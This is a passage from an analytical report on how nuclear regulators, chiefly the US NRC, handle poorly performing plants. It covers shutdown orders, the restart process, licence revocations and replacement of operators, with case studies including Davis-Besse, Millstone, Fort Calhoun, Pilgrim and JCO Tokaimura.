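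This worry turned out to be unnecessary. FirstEnergy's president told the inspector general that the company would have stopped the plant before the end of December if the NRC's experts had remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would have been enough. The director of the reactor office confirmed that the company had told the NRC it would stop the plant without an order.

In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied on behalf of all the commissioners, who rejected four of the five findings as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Meserve wrote that the staff considered costs only after agreeing that the delay was safe. He said the deadline had never been absolute, because the NRC had invited owners to justify a later date, and that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified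 one. The commissioners accepted part of the fifth finding, agreeing that the staff, who took a year to record their reasons, should have done so sooner.

Meserve also called it unfair to judge the decision by a hole that nobody at the NRC knew about. The staff had been right about the cracks. Workers found 24 of them in five nozzles, and the only one running around a nozzle was about an inch long and did not go through the wall. This is a fair defence of the staff's prediction but a weaker one of the delay. An inspection was meant to find out what condition the lid was in, and one in December would have exposed the hole weeks earlier. Meserve also did not mention in his reply that the company had offered to stop if asked.

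In May 2004, GAO reached a conclusion similar to the inspector general's. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to close a plant, so its staff used guidance for reviewing licence changes. GAO's consultants found that the staff's estimate of the risk was too low, and GAO said that even this estimate was above the level of risk the NRC normally accepts. The NRC (2004) called this last claim factually incorrect.

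The compromise also depended on information from the company that wanted it. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's condition in 2001. An owner bargaining over a shutdown date has a strong reason to make its plant look better than it is, and a regulator that cannot see inside the reactor will struggle to check its claims.

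After the discovery, the NRC took the usual negotiated route. It issued a confirmatory action letter recording what FirstEnergy would do about the damage, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The NRC had earlier hesitated over a shutdown of perhaps a few weeks, but it now kept the plant shut for two years, until March 2004, without difficulty.

### Ontario and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

In 1997 the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro laid up seven reactors without an order from its regulator. A team of outside experts led by an American, Carl Andognini, had rated its nuclear operations "minimally acceptable", meaning that the reactors were safe enough to run but well below the industry's standards. The company did not have enough skilled people to repair all 19 of its working reactors at once. On 13 August its board decided to lay up the four oldest reactors at Pickering and three at the Bruce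 station on Lake Huron, and to move their staff to the other twelve.

The company's president, Allan Kupcis, resigned. Ontario Hydro estimated the cost of the recovery at C$5 billion to C$8 billion, including replacement electricity, much of it from burning more coal. Five of the seven reactors restarted between 2003 and 2012.

A regulator would have found this shutdown hard to order because each reactor, on its own, was still acceptable. The shortage of staff mattered only because the company was trying to repair all the reactors. The owner, however, could consider the whole fleet and choose which plants to shut down temporarily.

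In Japan the regulator issued a formal ban, but the plant was already idle. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity, has seven reactors, none of which had run since 2012. It belongs to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owned Fukushima Daiichi. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The regulator then learned that equipment for detecting intruders had been broken in several places, in some cases for more than a month, and that TEPCO's substitute measures were inadequate. The regulator gave these failures the most serious of its four ratings.

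On 14 April 2021 the Nuclear Regulation Authority prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so the company could not load or run a reactor. TEPCO kept its licences and all its duties. The ban was to last until the authority judged that TEPCO could correct its own security problems. Inspectors spent more than 4,000 hours on the case before the authority lifted the ban on 27 December 2023.

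This narrow order worked well. It stopped only the step that leads to operation and let security, cooling and maintenance continue. The authority had an easier decision than the NRC faced at Davis-Besse, because Japan was already managing without the plant's electricity. The case therefore gives little indication of whether the authority would have stopped seven running reactors over the same failures.

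### Whether the NRC has criteria for ordering a shutdown

In 1987, GAO complained mainly that owners could not tell how bad a plant had to become before the NRC would close it. The commissioners could not tell either. At a congressional hearing in May 1986, all five were asked to define "undue risk", the condition that would justify a shutdown. James Asselstine said that the NRC should have closed Davis-Besse before its 1985 accident. Lando Zech knew of no event at any plant that year amounting to undue risk. Frederick Bernthal would have waited for a series of failures. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, thought there was no undue risk because plants had equipment and trained staff to cope. Thomas Roberts gave no definition.

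GAO recommended that the NRC write guidelines on the kinds of safety problem that could lead to a shutdown, but the NRC refused. According to GAO's record of the recommendation, the NRC believed that its existing process was good enough and did not want criteria that the public and utilities could consult. One of its directors argued that no "cookbook" could work, because every plant has its own design and licence. The NRC did accept GAO's later recommendation for criteria on restarting plants, and adopted them in March 1990. In 2004 GAO asked again for guidance on shutdowns, and the NRC still refused.

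The NRC had a point about designs, but the licences already deal with much of that problem. Each contains technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and the limits the plant must stay within. They often also set how soon the operator must shut down if the plant doesn't meet these requirements. At Davis-Besse, a confirmed leak through a nozzle would have required a complete shutdown within 30 hours. Such rules apply without any decision by the NRC, but only after somebody has found the fault. They also cannot measure managers' competence.

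Column 5 of the Action Matrix now fills part of the gap by describing unacceptable performance, and Peach Bottom in 1987 would meet that description. But the column has no numerical threshold and, it seems, no plant has ever been placed in it, so owners still have no example of how poor performance must be to qualify.

Davis-Besse in 2001 would not have fallen into any of the columns that lead to an order. The NRC rated its owner a good performer at the time, and inspectors who had noticed boric acid deposits did not realise what they could mean. The NRC has since written an internal procedure, LIC-504, for newly discovered safety problems. Under it, staff are to compare the options, which can include an immediate shutdown, and record their reasons. This corrects the poor record-keeping of 2001, but it doesn't give owners advance notice of what would close a plant, which GAO had asked for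 in 1987.

Guidelines could not remove judgement from these decisions, and a rigid threshold would sometimes close a plant for no good reason. But a more modest rule would have helped at Davis-Besse. If the NRC has concluded that it lacks reasonable assurance of safety, the owner should have to supply new evidence about the plant's condition before the NRC agrees to a later shutdown date. FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor cooler and train its operators better, but it supplied no new evidence about the lid.

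## How restart is decided, and when closure comes instead

After a badly run plant shuts down, the NRC has to decide when it may restart. For plants with serious performance problems, it can use chapter 0350 of its inspection manual, *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023). The chapter has no step for deciding that a plant should never restart. The owner makes that decision, and some owners have closed a plant after spending years trying to fix its problems.

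### The 0350 process

A plant normally has to meet four conditions to enter the process:

- it is in Column 4 or 5 of the Action Matrix, or has had a significant event;
- it is shut, or its owner has promised to shut it, because of those problems;
- an order or a confirmatory action letter prevents it from restarting;
- NRC managers decide to use the process.

Any plant in Column 5 goes into the process. For other plants, managers mainly consider how much the owner still has to find out about its problems. An owner that already understands them and has a sensible plan may stay under ordinary oversight, even though its plant is shut. The process needs so many staff that the manual warns of effects on inspection in all four NRC regions.

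The regional administrator sets up a panel of about nine NRC officials. A senior regional manager normally chairs it, the vice-chair comes from headquarters, and the plant's senior resident inspector is a member. The panel normally needs at least one headquarters official present to make a decision, so the regional office that oversaw the plant during its decline cannot clear the plant on its own.

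The panel's main tool is the restart checklist, which lists the problems the owner must resolve before running the reactor. A problem can go on the list for any of these reasons:

- the NRC rates it white or worse, even if it has nothing to do with the shutdown;
- the NRC has cited the owner for a violation over it;
- the owner can no longer keep the plant within its approved design;
- managers failed to stop an earlier serious problem from recurring;
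- the NRC doubts that the owner can work safely, for example because staff repeatedly ignore procedures;
- an order, a letter or a necessary licence change requires action before restart.

The panel also considers workers' complaints, an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture and, if it chooses, the backlog of overdue maintenance. It asks NRC staff whether they have concerns about a restart. Under the manual, the panel should seek the owner's agreement on what goes on the list.

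Inspectors carry out as much of the routine programme as they can while the plant is shut, and add special inspections for particular checklist items. Near the end, a team examines whether the equipment, staff and managers are ready. The NRC also considers having inspectors watch the startup around the clock. The panel should meet the owner in public about once a quarter, preferably near the plant, and hold a last public meeting on readiness before any approval.

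The regional administrator normally gives restart approval, with the agreement of the director of the reactor office and a deputy executive director. If an order is keeping the plant shut, the executive director or the commissioners may also have to agree, as the commissioners did at Peach Bottom. The panel usually stays in place for one or two quarters after restart. It can recommend a return to ordinary oversight once the plant has run safely, its performance is improving overall, and the owner has dealt with the causes of the shutdown and has an effective long-term programme. The regional office may then keep some extra oversight, as it may after a plant leaves Column 4.

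### What counts as improvement

The NRC lists several signs that a plant leaving Column 4 has really improved. New events and inspection findings should not reveal the same weaknesses, the owner's programme should have produced sustained results, and supplemental inspections should show progress in the main problem areas. Most of this evidence takes time to collect, and the best of it comes from operating the plant.

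A plant awaiting restart cannot supply that evidence. Many performance indicators mean little while a reactor is shut down, and several remain invalid for some time after it restarts. The panel therefore has to rely on tests, interviews, inspections of equipment and records, and observation of staff who know the NRC is watching. It can establish fairly well that a pump works or that an engineer has corrected a calculation, but it has much more difficulty judging whether a supervisor will stop the reactor over a small fault when the company is losing a million dollars a day.

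Each item on a checklist closes separately, usually after the owner submits a file and inspectors check the work. An owner can therefore complete the checklist without changing its organisation much. If an item asks for a new procedure or a training course, the owner can provide one and otherwise operate as before.

This had already happened at Millstone. In June 1992 its owner promised the NRC that it would improve the station's procedures. Inspectors later found that it had kept most of its promises, especially those to standardise the format of higher-level procedures and reduce their number. Yet poor procedures, and staff's failure to follow them, had persisted so long that the NRC made them a separate issue for restart.

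The 0350 process gives some protection against this. The safety culture assessment and the rule on recurring problems both direct attention to managers, and the NRC can continue its oversight after restart. But the panel has to approve the restart before it can see how the organisation behaves with a reactor running.

### Millstone, 1995 to 1999

All three Millstone reactors were shut by the end of March 1996. Unit 1 had stopped for refuelling in November 1995. The owner, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, shut Unit 2 in February because of a fault in its emergency cooling and Unit 3 in March because of faulty isolation valves. The NRC (1996) found significant failures to comply with the licences and required the commissioners' approval for each restart.

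The NRC then issued two orders. The first, a confirmatory order in August 1996, required independent engineers to check the owner's repairs to the plants' design. The second, issued in October without the owner's prior consent, dealt with the treatment of workers who raised safety concerns.

William Travers, then the NRC's executive director, describes the design check in *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* (1999). The owner first reviewed all 63 of the unit's important systems. A contractor, Parsons, then examined 11 of them in depth, along with the main features of the systems needed in an accident and about 460 past changes to the plant. The NRC controlled the choice of systems, and a Connecticut advisory council picked some of them, so the owner could not steer Parsons towards the systems where its own work was best.

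Parsons spent about 223,500 hours on Unit 2, the equivalent of more than 110 engineers working for a year. It found no fault that would have disabled a safety system, but it found 75 less serious departures from the approved design and 521 minor errors. The NRC spent about 9,500 hours inspecting this work, nearly five times the routine inspection hours a typical two-reactor site received in a year before the 2026 cuts. Its staff accepted that similar faults probably remained in systems Parsons had not examined, but expected them to be minor too.

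Changing how managers treated workers was harder. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) records that the company's own studies had found the same faults since 1991. Managers tended to punish people who raised concerns, and the company had not effectively carried out the studies' recommendations. The NRC was receiving an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone, a sign that workers did not trust the company to deal with their concerns.

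The order therefore required oversight by an outside organisation as well as another plan. The organisation had to have free access to the site, survey workers, investigate harassment where necessary, and report to the NRC and the company at the same time. Its oversight was to last until the company showed "by its performance" that it had corrected the problem.

The commissioners authorised Unit 3's restart in June 1998, subject to some remaining work. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this included better control of valve positions and better performance by operators as the plant heated up. The reactor started on 30 June. Little Harbor Consultants, the outside firm, continued its oversight after the restart (NRC, 1999). The commissioners lifted the October order only in March 1999, after seeing how managers treated workers for several months with a reactor running. This sensibly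 addressed the weakness of restart checklists, because the company could not end the oversight merely by completing its plan.

Unit 2 restarted in May 1999, after the NRC closed all 55 items on its list of significant issues. The owner still had a large backlog of less urgent work. Weeks before the restart, it postponed the corrections still outstanding from the Parsons review, moving the deadline from about June 2000 to the end of 2001. NRC inspectors found nothing on the list of deferred work that would have made the unit unsafe to run, but the change shows how quickly an owner can put off promised work once restart is near.

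Unit 1 never ran again. In July 1998 the owner told the NRC that it would close the reactor for economic reasons, so the unit no longer needed an independent design check. Unit 1 was the oldest and smallest of the three, and would have produced the least electricity to cover the cost of the check and any repairs. Although the NRC had not asked for the reactor to close, its order probably made closure more likely.

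### Fort Calhoun, 2011 to 2016

Fort Calhoun, north of Omaha, belonged to the Omaha Public Power District (OPPD), a publicly owned utility. Its single reactor produced 478 megawatts, less than any other commercial reactor in the country. OPPD shut it down for refuelling on 9 April 2011. The Missouri River then flooded the site, and in June a fire damaged electrical equipment. The NRC had criticised the plant's flood protection in 2010, and it later rated the problems behind the fire red.

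The NRC moved the plant into the 0350 process on 13 December 2011. OPPD's *Fort Calhoun Station Integrated Performance Improvement Plan Rev. 3* refers to a confirmatory action letter of June 2012 with six commitments and a restart checklist. The NRC (2013) added three more actions in February 2013. The outage had begun as ordinary refuelling, but it had become a review of much of the plant and how OPPD ran it.

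OPPD had no other reactors to borrow experienced managers from, so it brought in Exelon, then the largest American nuclear operator, in January 2012. That August, World Nuclear News' *Fort Calhoun under new management* (2012) reported that Exelon would take over the plant's management under a contract that could last until the licence expired in 2033. Exelon supplied the managers and methods, but OPPD kept the licence and so remained responsible for the plant's safety.

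Much of the organisational work was due to continue after the restart. OPPD's *Fort Calhoun Station Driving Through Restart* (2013) lists post-restart actions on "fundamental performance deficiencies", control of the plant's design, the system for finding and fixing problems, and integration with Exelon's other plants. Continuing this work after restart was reasonable, because such changes take years and some can only be tested during operation, but it also meant that the NRC approved the restart of an organisation that was still being rebuilt.

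The NRC approved Fort Calhoun's restart on 17 December 2013 and declared that "the plant, people and processes are ready", according to World Nuclear News' *Fort Calhoun restarts after extended outage*. The reactor started the next day, after a 32-month outage. The NRC kept the plant under special oversight until spring 2015, longer than the one or two quarters now expected under the manual.

In June 2016 OPPD's board voted to close Fort Calhoun. Gas and wind power had become cheap, and a small reactor needs many of the same guards, engineers and operators as a large one. OPPD's managers forecast that closure would save more than $700 million over 20 years. The reactor closed permanently on 24 October 2016, 34 months after it restarted, which was about as long as the earlier shutdown had lasted.

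The extra NRC oversight had ended more than a year before the vote, so it was not a direct reason for closing. The recovery fixed many of the plant's faults, but the reactor was still small. OPPD would probably have saved money by asking in 2011 whether the plant could compete, although gas and power prices were harder to foresee then.

### Fifty-one long outages

Long recoveries were once fairly common. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, the Union of Concerned Scientists' 2006 report, counts 51 outages of a year or more at 41 American reactors since 1966. Its author, David Lochbaum, is a nuclear engineer who worked in the industry for nearly 20 years before becoming a prominent critic of the NRC. He divided the outages into three groups.

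| Type of outage | Definition | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Damage recovery | Repairs after an accident or other damaging event | 4 |
| Component replacement or repair | Work on a large worn part, such as a steam generator | 11 |
| Safety restoration | Repair of many faults that had built up across the plant | 36 |

The shortest outage, at Maine Yankee, lasted one year and four days. The longest, at Browns Ferry 1, had already lasted 21 years when Lochbaum wrote, and the reactor did not restart until 2007. The median safety outage lasted about 2.3 years, slightly less than Fort Calhoun's.

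Ten reactors had two long outages each, but the two were usually of different kinds. Pilgrim, for example, first stopped to replace pipes and later because of a general decline. Only Davis-Besse and Sequoyah 1 had both outages in the safety group. Relapse therefore seems less common than the total of ten suggests, although this count misses any relapse that did not lead to another long outage.

Lochbaum's data don't fully support some of his claims. He writes in his summary that 38 reactors were shut since Three Mile Island to restore safety margins, but his table puts only 32 of them in the safety group. He also wrote that safety outages were "booming". Their share of long outages did grow, but their number fell from 17 in 1986–1995 to 9 in 1996–2005, and only one of those nine began after 1997.

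The count is also a poor guide to how often recoveries fail, because Lochbaum set out to study reactors that had restarted. He made an exception for Browns Ferry 1 but left out Millstone 1, which had closed for good. A long outage is better evidence that the plant had declined for a long time before anyone stopped it than that the NRC was lax throughout, since a strict regulator might keep a plant shut for longer.

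### What became of the worst performers

Lochbaum later ranked 106 reactors by their average column in the Action Matrix from late 2000 to the end of 2023, in *Reactor Performance* (2024), published by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear. The average for all reactors was 1.22, so most spent nearly all their time in Column 1. The average is a crude measure because it gives a move from Column 3 to Column 4 the same weight as one from Column 1 to Column 2, but it still identifies the plants that spent longest under extra oversight.

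| Reactor | Average column | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Calhoun, Nebraska | 2.28 | Closed in 2016 |
| Kewaunee, Wisconsin | 1.76 | Closed in 2013 |
| Point Beach 1, Wisconsin | 1.76 | Still in service |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio | 1.76 | Still in service |
| Perry, Ohio | 1.72 | Still in service |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | 1.69 | Closed in 2019 |
| Point Beach 2, Wisconsin | 1.68 | Still in service |
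| Browns Ferry 1, Alabama | 1.60 | Still in service |
| Cooper, Nebraska | 1.57 | Still in service |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 1 | 1.56 | Still in service |

Between 2013 and 2022, American owners permanently closed three of the ten worst performers in the ranking and ten of the other 96 reactors. A reactor in the bottom ten was therefore about three times as likely to close as one of the others. The numbers are small, and poor performance may partly reflect something else that makes a plant uneconomic, such as age or an owner short of money.

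Kewaunee shows why the link is hard to interpret. Its worst period under the Action Matrix was in the mid-2000s, years before its owner, Dominion, closed it. Dominion had failed to find a buyer, and its contracts to sell the plant's electricity were about to end at a time of low prices. Perry and Davis-Besse also nearly closed for economic reasons. Their owner announced in 2018 that it would shut both, then reversed the decision in 2019 after Ohio approved a subsidy.

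The plants that recovered in the late 1990s fared better in the ranking. Ten reactors in Lochbaum's earlier count began safety outages between 1995 and 1997 and later restarted. Nine of them did better than the national average after 2000, including both surviving Millstone reactors, at 1.19 for Unit 2 and 1.05 for Unit 3. LaSalle 1 in Illinois, which had been shut for almost two years, tied for the best record in the country.

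These figures are the strongest evidence that a long, closely supervised recovery can last, and they suggest that these plants did not merely complete their paperwork and go back to their old habits. They do not show that the checklists alone were responsible, since several of the plants also got new managers or owners. The figures also omit plants that never restarted, where recovery might have been hardest.

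### Pilgrim, 2015 to 2019

Pilgrim's closure was announced so soon after the NRC moved the plant into Column 4 in September 2015 that the NRC might appear to have caused it. Karl Herchenroeder reported in the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the latest finding concerned valves that relieve pressure in the reactor vessel after a shutdown. Six weeks after the move, the owner, Entergy, announced that it would close Pilgrim by June 2019, 13 years before its licence expired.

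Entergy gave market conditions and higher operating costs as its reasons for closing Pilgrim. It said that cheap natural gas had reduced current and expected power prices by about $10 per megawatt-hour, which would cost the plant more than $40 million a year in revenue. It also expected to spend tens of millions of dollars preparing for the NRC's broadest supplemental inspection. Even at $60 million, this one-off expense would equal only about a year and a half of the lost revenue, which would have exceeded $500 million over the 13 years left on the licence.

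The comparison somewhat understates the effect of oversight, because inspectors might have required expensive new equipment. An owner that expects to lose money on a plant also has little reason to pay for even a small recovery. The NRC's decision therefore probably affected when Entergy announced the closure, and it made waiting for better prices more expensive.

Entergy could have avoided the cost of the inspection by closing Pilgrim at once, but it refuelled the reactor in 2017 and ran it until 31 May 2019, partly because it had promised to supply capacity to the New England grid until then. It also completed enough of the recovery for the NRC to return Pilgrim to Column 1 in March 2019, less than three months before it closed.

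Pilgrim reached Column 4 through repeated white findings and indicators, a route that the NRC abolished in 2026. The same record would now put it in Column 2, where the inspection is much smaller and cheaper. The new rules might have saved the plant if oversight costs had been decisive, but they would not have changed the low power prices.

Entergy's decisions about two other plants also suggest that prices mattered more. Within three weeks of the Pilgrim announcement, it said it would close FitzPatrick in New York, which had a better safety record but sold power into a similar market. FitzPatrick stayed open only after New York agreed to subsidise nuclear plants and Exelon agreed to buy it. Arkansas Nuclear One had entered Column 4 in March 2015, six months before Pilgrim, and its two reactors faced the same kind of inspection. Entergy ran that plant through a regulated utility, which could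 seek to pass its costs on to customers. Entergy paid for the plant's recovery, returned both reactors to Column 1 in 2018 and kept them running.

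## Replacing the operator, and the few licences that were revoked

Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim closed because their owners chose to close them. Neither the NRC nor its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, appears ever to have revoked a power reactor's operating licence for poor safety performance. The evidence is indirect, because the NRC does not seem to have published a statement confirming this. Its public collection of serious enforcement actions against reactor licensees goes back only to 1996 and groups orders to modify, suspend or revoke a licence under a single category, "ORDER", so an entry can look more drastic than it is. The May 2016 entry for Palisades, for example, is the confirmatory order about the leaking tank. For earlier years, the best evidence is GAO's 1997 statement that the NRC had only once ordered an operating plant to shut down. GAO's count had gaps, but a revocation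 would have been hard to overlook.

Even after about half the core of Three Mile Island Unit 2 melted in 1979, the NRC did not revoke the owner's licence. That July it suspended the owner's authority to operate the reactor, but as the licensee the company still had to keep the damaged fuel cool and clean up the plant. It had removed nearly all the fuel by 1990. In 2020 the licence passed to a company set up to dismantle the reactor.

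### Petitions to suspend or revoke

Outsiders have often asked the NRC to go further under section 2.206 of its rules, which lets anyone make such a request. One of the broadest requests came on 29 March 1979, the day after the Three Mile Island accident. The Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power, a Pennsylvania group, asked the NRC to suspend the licence of every pressurised water reactor, the most common American type.

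In its petition, reproduced in the NRC's *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* (1979), the coalition pointed out that every such reactor must have emergency cooling that keeps the fuel from melting, even if the largest pipe breaks completely. The accident had started with something less severe, and some fuel had still melted. The coalition concluded that the safety calculations behind all the licences were invalid, and that the NRC should suspend or revoke them.

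The coalition was right about the melting, which inspections of the core confirmed only in the 1980s. But the operators had cut back the emergency cooling because they misunderstood what was happening in the reactor, so the accident did not prove that the cooling system was too weak. The request would have stopped more than 40 reactors, good and bad alike. The NRC did not formally acknowledge it until 23 November, when it promised a decision "within a reasonable time". It never suspended the licences as a group, but it required changes to equipment, training and procedures across the industry.

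A later petition concerned Peach Bottom alone. In October 1994 the Maryland Safe Energy Coalition issued a press release demanding that the NRC shut both reactors immediately, and the NRC treated it as a petition. According to the NRC's *Peco Energy Company Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1996), the coalition had four concerns:

- a fire in the insulation near control cables could cause a meltdown;
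- cracks in the structure around Unit 3's fuel might mean cracks elsewhere in the reactor vessel;
- both reactors had been without emergency cooling water for an hour that August;
- an NRC report described other chronic problems.

The NRC rejected the fire request in April 1996 and the other three in June, 18 and 20 months after the coalition had asked for an immediate shutdown. The coalition had made rejection easier by adopting another group's demands about the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey without giving information to show that they applied to Peach Bottom. The NRC had already rejected the Oyster Creek request in August 1995.

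There seems to be no complete count of how often petitions succeed. The NRC's inspector general found in 2017 that none of the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 had led to an order. Some may still have prompted an inspection or a question to the owner, but the procedure looks close to useless for getting a licence suspended. The office that decides a petition usually also oversees the plant, so granting it would often mean admitting that the office's own oversight had been too weak.

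### The licence extensions reversed in 2022

Critics have done better when the NRC was deciding on a licence application and they could demand a hearing. Four environmental groups opposed an extension that would let the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida run for up to 80 years. One of their arguments was that the NRC had relied on a general environmental study, which its own rule allowed only for an "initial" renewal, from 40 years to 60. The NRC rejected this argument in 2020. On 24 February 2022 a new majority of commissioners accepted it and applied the same reasoning to two reactors at Peach Bottom.

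All four reactors already had their extensions. The Turkey Point order let the owner keep its renewed licences "but with shortened terms", as quoted in a legal analysis that the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert reposted in *Comments requested on Peach Bottom Atomic Power Stations License rollback*. The end dates moved from the early 2050s back to the early 2030s. Commissioner David Wright dissented and called the reversal "arbitrary", according to the Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants*. The institute, which supports nuclear power, also attacked the decision but accepted that the NRC had not rescinded the licences.

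The owners had done nothing wrong, so this was not revocation for cause. The reactors kept running, and the first of the lost years would not begin until 2032, so the NRC had ten years to fix its environmental review. It restored Turkey Point's later end dates in September 2024. The NRC could withdraw permission for the 2030s and 2040s fairly easily because nobody yet depended on that electricity.

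### Revoked licences for radioactive sources

The NRC also licenses companies that use radioactive material outside reactors, and it has revoked several of those licences. Many of the companies were industrial radiographers, who use gamma rays to look for hidden flaws in welds and pipes.

The NRC found failures in maintenance and record-keeping at KTL Roudebush Testing, a Kansas City firm licensed for iridium-192 sources and for portable gauges containing caesium and americium (*KTL Roudebush Testing, Kansas City, MO; Order Revoking License*, 2005). It also concluded that a Mr Roudebush had deliberately given inspectors inaccurate information and withheld required records from them. It suspended the licence with immediate effect in March 2004 and revoked it about ten months later.

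That order dealt with the hazard before it ended the licence. Under the NRC's *EA-04-178*, the company had to transfer all its radioactive material to someone else and test for leaks any source that had not been tested recently. It had to give the NRC five working days' notice so that inspectors could watch, and then certify the transfer under oath. The revocation apparently took effect only after that. The NRC did much the same with Western Industrial X-Ray in Wyoming in 1994. It suspended the licence in June. In September it ordered the company to transfer its material at once and revoked the licence, though the revocation did not take effect immediately.

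In other cases the problem was mainly dishonesty. J&L Testing, in Pennsylvania, lost its licence in April 1998 for violations that included deliberate false statements, according to the NRC's *EA-96-110* (1998). An inspection had uncovered the violations almost three years earlier. Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Revokes License of West Virginia Company* reproduces a notice about APINDE, a radiography company that had submitted an inaccurate training certificate and had no qualified radiation safety officer. The NRC can also act faster. *In the Matter of Mattingly Testing Services, Inc* (2010) revoked a Montana radiographer's licence with immediate effect, more than five years before it was due to expire.

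These licences are easier to revoke because the hazard is easy to remove. An iridium source is a small metal capsule in a shielded container that one or two people can carry. It loses half its radioactivity every 74 days, so only about 3 per cent is left after a year. The manufacturer or another licensed company can take it away, and customers can hire a different radiographer. A small irradiator, such as those hospitals use to treat blood, may weigh a tonne or more, but a specialist firm can remove it quickly. These sources can injure or kill people who mishandle them, so the NRC has good reason to act. But nobody has to keep a radiography company in business to make its material safe, whereas a large reactor has around 100 tonnes of fuel in its core and years of used fuel in its pool.

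### JCO at Tokaimura

A Japanese case comes closer to the revocation of a reactor licence. JCO ran a plant at Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo, that converted uranium for reactor fuel. On 30 September 1999 its workers poured uranium solution from buckets into a tank that was not designed for it, and put in about seven times the permitted amount. This started a nuclear chain reaction that continued on and off for about 20 hours and killed two workers.

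Japan's Science and Technology Agency revoked JCO's operating permission on 28 March 2000. It was the first such revocation in Japan, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *News Watch* (2000), the newsletter of a group opposed to nuclear power. In three earlier cases the government had only suspended operations. Physics Today's *In the Wake of Tokaimura, Japan Rethinks Its Nuclear Future* reported in December 1999 that JCO had already lost its licence. It probably said this because the government had by then made clear that it intended to revoke the licence.

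ATOMICA (2001), a Japanese nuclear encyclopaedia, attributes the revocation to specific breaches of the reactor regulation law, such as changing equipment without approval, rather than to the accident as a whole. The current law lets the regulator respond to an unapproved change by revoking the permission or suspending operations for up to a year. The earlier suspensions suggest that the government had a similar choice in 2000 and took the harsher option.

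Revoking JCO's licence stopped very little, because the company had not processed any uranium since the accident. JCO stayed on the site and obtained a new permit to handle nuclear fuel, but only for cleaning up and looking after the material already there. It was still responsible a quarter of a century later, when it reported to the prefecture's governor on an October 2024 fire in a temporary tent inside the waste-water building (*総合排水処理棟における火災について(第2報)*, 2025).

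JCO's parent company, Sumitomo Metal Mining, could also pay for the accident, which it expected to cost it 14.5 billion yen, including 13 billion in compensation to residents and businesses. Japan could manage without the plant, but fuel makers had to rely more on foreign suppliers because only one other Japanese company did the same conversion work for pressurised water reactors. The plant was also idle. Few operating power reactors would meet all three conditions.

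Japanese law now makes clear who looks after a site once the licence has gone. Under article 22-9 of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material, Nuclear Fuel Material* (1957), in its 2019 version, a fuel company that loses its permission still counts as the licensee for most safety and security duties. It must submit a decommissioning plan and may not start dismantling until the regulator approves the plan. The duties last until the regulator confirms that the work is complete, and if the company is dissolved they pass to its liquidator or bankruptcy trustee. A parallel article covers power reactors. These rules give the regulator firmer control than ONR would have over a former British licensee.

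### Changing the operator and keeping the plant

If the managers are the problem, a regulator may prefer that different people run the plant. This can happen in several ways, but the regulator cannot complete any of them alone.

| Route | Who must agree | What happens to the licence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale with licence transfer | Seller, buyer and regulator | It moves to the buyer | A competent buyer that expects the plant to make money |
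| Outside management contract | Owner and contractor | It stays with the owner | A contractor with experienced managers to spare |
| Regulator's call for a new operator | Whoever controls the plant, and the new operator | It changes hands if a successor takes over | An organisation able and willing to take on the plant |

In the United States, nobody can transfer a reactor licence without the NRC's written consent. The buyer must show that it has the technical skill and the money to run the plant and eventually decommission it. Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act entitles anyone whose interests a transfer may affect to request a hearing. This process can slow even a transfer within one corporate group. At a Senate hearing in the late 1990s, a senator complained of NRC decisions that took too long, citing the transfer of the licence for the Vogtle plant in Georgia from one subsidiary to another.

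The law also limits foreign buyers. According to the NRC (2016), a plant cannot be wholly foreign-owned, even indirectly, and no smaller foreign share is automatically acceptable. The NRC's staff had not approved foreign ownership above 50 per cent, except in one unusual case where American citizens held most of the foreign parent's shares. These limits rule out some experienced operators as sole owners.

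Clinton, a single-reactor plant in Illinois, shut down in September 1996, and its recovery went badly. In early 1998 its owner, Illinois Power, brought in managers from PECO Energy under a management contract. The reactor restarted in 1999, and at the end of that year Illinois Power sold it to AmerGen, a company that PECO and British Energy owned equally.

PECO was the new name of Philadelphia Electric, whose operators had been found asleep at Peach Bottom. About 11 years after the NRC shut that plant, the company was capable enough to rescue another owner's plant. It later became part of Exelon, which took over managing Fort Calhoun. If the NRC had revoked the Peach Bottom licence in 1987, the industry might have lost a company that became one of its strongest operators.

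A management contract is quicker than a sale because the owner keeps the licence. It can bring in better managers within weeks, and the owner can end it if the managers fail. But the owner is still responsible for safety, so it needs enough expertise of its own to judge the contractor's work. If the contractor will make the final decisions on safety, the NRC treats the arrangement as a licence transfer that needs its consent.

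In Britain a new operator needs a new licence. The government can avoid relicensing at sites it controls by changing who owns the licensee. In July 2021 the Ministry of Defence took AWE back from a consortium led by Lockheed Martin, and AWE kept its licences. The regulator returned AWE's Burghfield site to routine attention the following year, though the site's improvement programme had started well before the change of ownership.

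The NRC can give an owner a strong reason to sell a reactor by keeping it shut, but no regulator can create a buyer. Buyers consider power prices as well as repairs, as Dominion found when it tried to sell Kewaunee. Replacing the operator works best for a plant of a common design, in a good market, whose main problem is its management.

### Monju, 2015 to 2016

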